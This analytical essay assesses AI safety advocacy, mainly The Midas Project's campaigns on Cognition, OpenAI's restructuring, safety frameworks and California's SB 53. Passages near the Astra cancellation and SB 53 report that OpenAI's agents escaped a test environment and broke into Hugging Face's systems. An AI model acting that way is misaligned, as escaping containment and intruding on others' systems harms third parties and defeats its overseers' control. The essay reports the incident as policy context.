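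A comment under Leahy and Alfour's post, apparently by the same reader, gave reasons to doubt that the companies would be candid if left alone. When a senator asked Altman at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 about an earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, Altman talked about jobs. He spoke of "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. On a podcast, Amodei had implied a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, but he did not mention it in Senate testimony. The comment also noted that a company that has just accepted a promised $4 billion from Amazon has a strong motive to decide that its newest model is not yet dangerous enough to trigger the company's safeguards.

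This strongly supports publicising what the leaders believe and having someone other than the company judge its tests, but it gives less support to attacking a company for publishing a policy. Whether a responsible scaling policy counts as cooperation depends on what the campaign demands. Someone who demands a halt will see the policy as a substitute that makes a halt less likely, while someone who demands better testing will see it as a first step towards it. Control AI was not running a corporate campaign in Johnston's sense, because it was also trying to influence governments at the summit and its advertisements made no demand that a company could meet to end them. It takes credit for the summit's final statement not endorsing scaling policies and for the Prime Minister refusing to use the term, but offers no evidence that the advertisements caused either.

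Johnston's fears have not come true so far. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul the following year to adopt safety policies, and Amodei was calling for slower AI development in 2026, even though opponents used those calls against Anthropic. But one short campaign in London is weak evidence about the effects of sustained attacks.

The case for praise also depends on these policies being hard to abandon. The Nonlinear Library's recording from July 2024 argued that companies could and would easily discard them once they became inconvenient. Johnston replied that a company that did so would look hypocritical to regulators and its own staff, and that large organisations find established procedures hard to change. Johnston added that the company might be sued if it had used the policy to win over investors or customers, but had no legal expertise or examples to support this point. Johnston agreed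 that the risk of abandonment was a reason to want binding laws as well. Some food manufacturers have deleted their cage-free policies, so embarrassment alone does not always stop companies from abandoning their commitments.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Another reader of Johnston's post wanted some groups to praise AI companies more while others punished them more. The reader thought there was almost no chance that AI leaders would go quiet, since they would lose control of the debate, and believed animal and climate campaigns had shown that extreme activism makes moderates' work easier. Johnston accepted that a radical flank may make modest change more acceptable in general, but replied that attacking a modest reform doesn't necessarily make that same reform more likely. In Johnston's experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had strengthened the myth that the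 change was meaningless, despite evidence that it nearly halved the hours hens spend suffering. The reader was persuaded on this point and retracted the comment.

Research gives some support to both of them. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, the sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues found that a radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. Radical tactics produced this effect but radical demands did not, which is a problem for AI safety, where Johnston had noticed radical demands and rather mild protests. The experiments measured what the public thinks of moderate groups rather than what companies decide to do. They also did not test what happens when radicals attack the moderates' own proposal, so Johnston's distinction still rests mainly on experience from hen welfare campaigns.

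Johnston has no general objection to radicals. In a comment about Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who disrupted meetings to protest against slavery, Johnston argued that people in effective altruism underrate what radicals did for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights. Johnston also warned that the success of fascist movements makes it hard to believe that radicalism favours whoever is right. When announcing The Midas Project in June 2024, Johnston wrote that much of the activism that dismissed companies' self-regulation or demanded a global halt was valuable. Johnston was then "a proud volunteer and board member" of PauseAI, which wants such a halt. Supporting a halt is consistent with campaigning for smaller changes, since, as one critic of Leahy and Alfour observed, a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign honestly for $15.

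In a late 2024 funding appeal for The Midas Project, however, Johnston wrote that Control AI's campaigns were making strategic mistakes and "pointing corporate incentives the wrong way". Control AI has since turned to lawmakers. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 analysis that compares this work with eight other British campaigns, rates it as highly cost-effective for anyone worried about extinction. Johnston's objection applies much less to such lobbying, because a law can bind companies that publish no policy as well as those that publish a weak one.

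## What the campaigns have achieved

Johnston set up The Midas Project in early 2024. Its first campaign is the easiest to judge because it made one clear demand of one target, the coding company Cognition.

### Cognition

In June 2024, Cognition was less than a year old and investors valued it at $2 billion. It was developing Devin, an AI agent that can browse the web, write code and run it independently. In the launch announcement, Johnston wrote that the company seemed to have published no safety policy and had not answered the group's emails. The group demanded a policy based on evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do dangerous things.

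One commenter would have targeted a developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, rather than Cognition, which seemed to be mostly adapting such models. The commenter expected much of the danger to come from developers using their own models for AI research, and thought companies like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away. Johnston largely agreed about the danger but wanted to start small. Cognition was making a risky product, was far behind on safety and looked too small to ignore a campaign.

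On 4 September 2024 Cognition published its first acceptable use policy, which Johnston counted as a response to the campaign. The policy bans customers from using Cognition's products for purposes such as fraud, malware and surveillance. The current version, from January 2026, still does not commit Cognition to testing anything itself, so it does not meet the demand. The campaign may have had little to do with even this small concession, since software companies routinely publish such rules as they gain customers. Johnston had written that the group planned to continue until it won, but its best-known work since then has been about OpenAI.

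In his funding appeal of late 2024, Johnston acknowledged that The Midas Project did not have a strong record of changing how AI companies assess risk. It had run since the summer on less than $25,000 and volunteers' time, with Johnston as its only full-time employee. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it was seeking another $119,000. Some institutions considered such adversarial work too great a legal and reputational risk to fund. The group also takes no contributions from the companies it monitors or their leaders.

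Johnston suspected that companies don't take a threat to their reputation seriously until a campaign reaches a critical mass. This is plausible but hard to test, because a campaign would fail in the same way whether it was too small or its method didn't work on AI companies. Still, without signs of clear impact, the group would consider closing or changing course, and Johnston was inclined to close it rather than run it at that size indefinitely. He also thought the group could do harm by antagonising staff at AI companies and putting them off safety. That would be a serious loss, because staff are among the few people with direct influence over managers.

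### The Seoul Tracker

Sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit of governments and companies, held in Paris in February 2025. On its first day, Johnston launched the Seoul Tracker, a website that graded each company's written policy and, where there was evidence, how well the company had followed it. He asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take".

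The deadline was a fair test of the race to the top because the companies had made their promises in public, no law forced them to do the minimum, and any of them could have won attention with an early and rigorous policy. Johnston found both compliance and quality "much worse than I would have hoped" and saw little urgency. His group was slightly more positive in its press release, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, and credited many of the companies with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

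According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies had signed up by December 2025, and twelve of the signatories (60%) had published policies. That is close to the rate at which food companies had kept their cage-free pledges, but those companies had to change what they bought, while an AI company can keep this promise by publishing a document.

The more demanding parts of the policies have not lasted well. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade the main developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July the panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems crossed danger thresholds. A pause is the most expensive commitment in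 a safety policy, so under Johnston's own cost rule we would expect companies to abandon it first. The retreat is still a bad result for the race to the top, because these companies were supposed to lead it.

It isn't clear that grades change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but a company's rank can change even if the company doesn't care about the index, and no study seems to have separated the index's influence from other causes. There is better evidence that exposure by journalists changes what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so only after the press revealed its severe limits on criticism of the company. However, publishing a policy takes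 little effort, and the journalists in this case had a specific scandal to report.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2024 it planned to restructure so that the nonprofit would no longer oversee its business, and The Midas Project opposed this for more than a year. The group co-led a petition in 2024, and Johnston later built a web page that made it easy to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and were already reviewing the plan. In June 2025 the group and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, an online collection of evidence about the company's governance, leadership and culture. That summer The Midas Project organised an open letter raising concerns about the restructuring.

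Johnston did not expect the attorneys general to block the deal, but thought that the amount of scrutiny might significantly change its terms. This was a good forecast. OpenAI dropped the original plan in May 2025, and in October the two attorneys general accepted a revised one with conditions. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones:

- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
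- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year and warn the Attorney General at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control.

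These concessions are large compared with the original plan, but smaller compared with how OpenAI already worked. The nonprofit already controlled OpenAI, and the memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to stop a release. Much of what the critics won was keeping existing safeguards, though they also won some new reporting requirements.

It is hard to say how much The Midas Project contributed to this. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta likewise credits a long investigation and extensive negotiations. As elected officials, both had an incentive to claim credit, but they also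 had legal power over the deal, which no campaigner had. OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk was also suing the company, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, was challenging the plan. Johnston had found almost no earlier examples of members of the public writing to attorneys general, so the letters may have stood out, but nobody has shown that they changed any particular condition.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the deal, found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement on board membership. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board less than two months before the deadline, but nine of the eleven directors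 still sat on both boards. The critics also say OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams, including the one responsible for preparedness, and they doubt that a committee of part-time directors has enough staff to supervise the company.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new version of Astra. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that it did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Campaigners want this kind of costly restraint. But two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and fear of another such incident is a likelier cause of the cancellation than the conditions of 2025.

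### The subpoena

In 2025, while the attorneys general were still deciding, OpenAI served Johnston with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. OpenAI wanted The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other campaigners about the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes a nearly identical demand on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas.

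OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said they were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors, and suggested that The Midas Project had suddenly appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. If OpenAI had asked whether Musk was funding him, he wrote, he would have answered "man I wish". He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork before the attorneys general decided. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great", though he also thought Musk was out to get the company.

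Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that, according to Johnston, insurance brokers also refused to cover The Midas Project after the press reported on the subpoena. A large nonprofit has lawyers to handle a subpoena, but The Midas Project had only one full-time employee less than a year earlier.

OpenAI had clearly noticed its critics, but whether it feared them depends on its motive, which is disputed. Kwon says the company was worried about Musk and wanted to know who was working for him. Johnston says it believed a few small nonprofits could influence the attorneys general, which would be evidence that they had leverage. The breadth of the demands somewhat supports Johnston, since OpenAI did not need every conversation with a journalist to find out who funded its critics, but lawyers in large lawsuits often ask for more than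 they need.

OpenAI conceded nothing by sending a subpoena. Johnston's cost rule leaves out companies that respond by making the campaign more expensive to run. Food companies could do this too, but the danger is greater when the target is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the campaign depends on one person.

### Turning promises into law

The Midas Project has since put more effort into holding companies to promises they have already made. It was among the groups that urged support for SB 53, a California bill, in a letter published by Encode AI (2025). The governor signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large AI developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and not mislead the public about whether they are following it. They choose what goes into the framework and can change it.

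The legislature had weakened the bill. To satisfy opponents, it dropped the requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. OpenAI (2025) had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin called a letter from OpenAI an attempt to gut the bill, while Kwon said the company had only commented on how to make it consistent with other standards.

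Without audits, someone has to notice when a company breaks its commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. This leaves a clear role for a watchdog, which The Midas Project took up within weeks.

Its first allegation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested that this model could not, but admitted it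 had no definitive way to measure this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin, who had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to meet its legal duties. It covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Each category except manipulation has three risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that by September The Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of at least three violations. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then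 GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier in any category. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

OpenAI's own wording gives it some defence on the missing tiers. It promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But it also says that it currently estimates loss-of-control risk, reviews the tiers in each category before accepting a risk, and documents the results in the transparency reports California requires. If it has published no such assessment for three releases, The Midas Project's complaint looks strong, whatever the right label for the tier. The case also shows that making promises enforceable gives a company's lawyers a reason to fill them with qualifications.

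There is no public sign that California has acted on either complaint. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is trivial for a company of its size. An official finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it much more.

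OpenAI has nevertheless changed its position on regulation, though the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 seems to have influenced it more than any complaint did. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that narrowing it had been a mistake (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Its proposals included independent audits, which legislators had removed a year earlier. California's Attorney General is investigating the break-in, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

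Campaigners can claim some credit for California's SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and they want California to build its capacity to check companies' claims. If it does, the state will depend less on a small nonprofit to read safety reports.

### Greg Brockman and the super PAC

The clearest recent retreat under pressure at OpenAI involved political donations. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Brockman stopped at $25 million after a backlash, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

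Johnston had helped draw attention to the donations. In June 2026 he discussed Brockman's funding and the super PAC's network on Robert Wright's podcast, in *The AI Lobby's Dirty Tricks* (Wright, 2026). That month Brockman told colleagues on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more. Some of the most visible opposition came later. Reports that OpenAI employees had given over $200,000 to a rival super PAC appeared in July, and about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money in September. Brockman's message suggests that the mood inside the company mattered most, which fits the commenter's advice that Johnston concentrate on employees.

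Brockman's concession was also very different from a safety measure, because stopping a personal donation saves money and doesn't delay a model. By the time the news came out, Leading the Future had already helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favours stricter AI rules, in a congressional primary.
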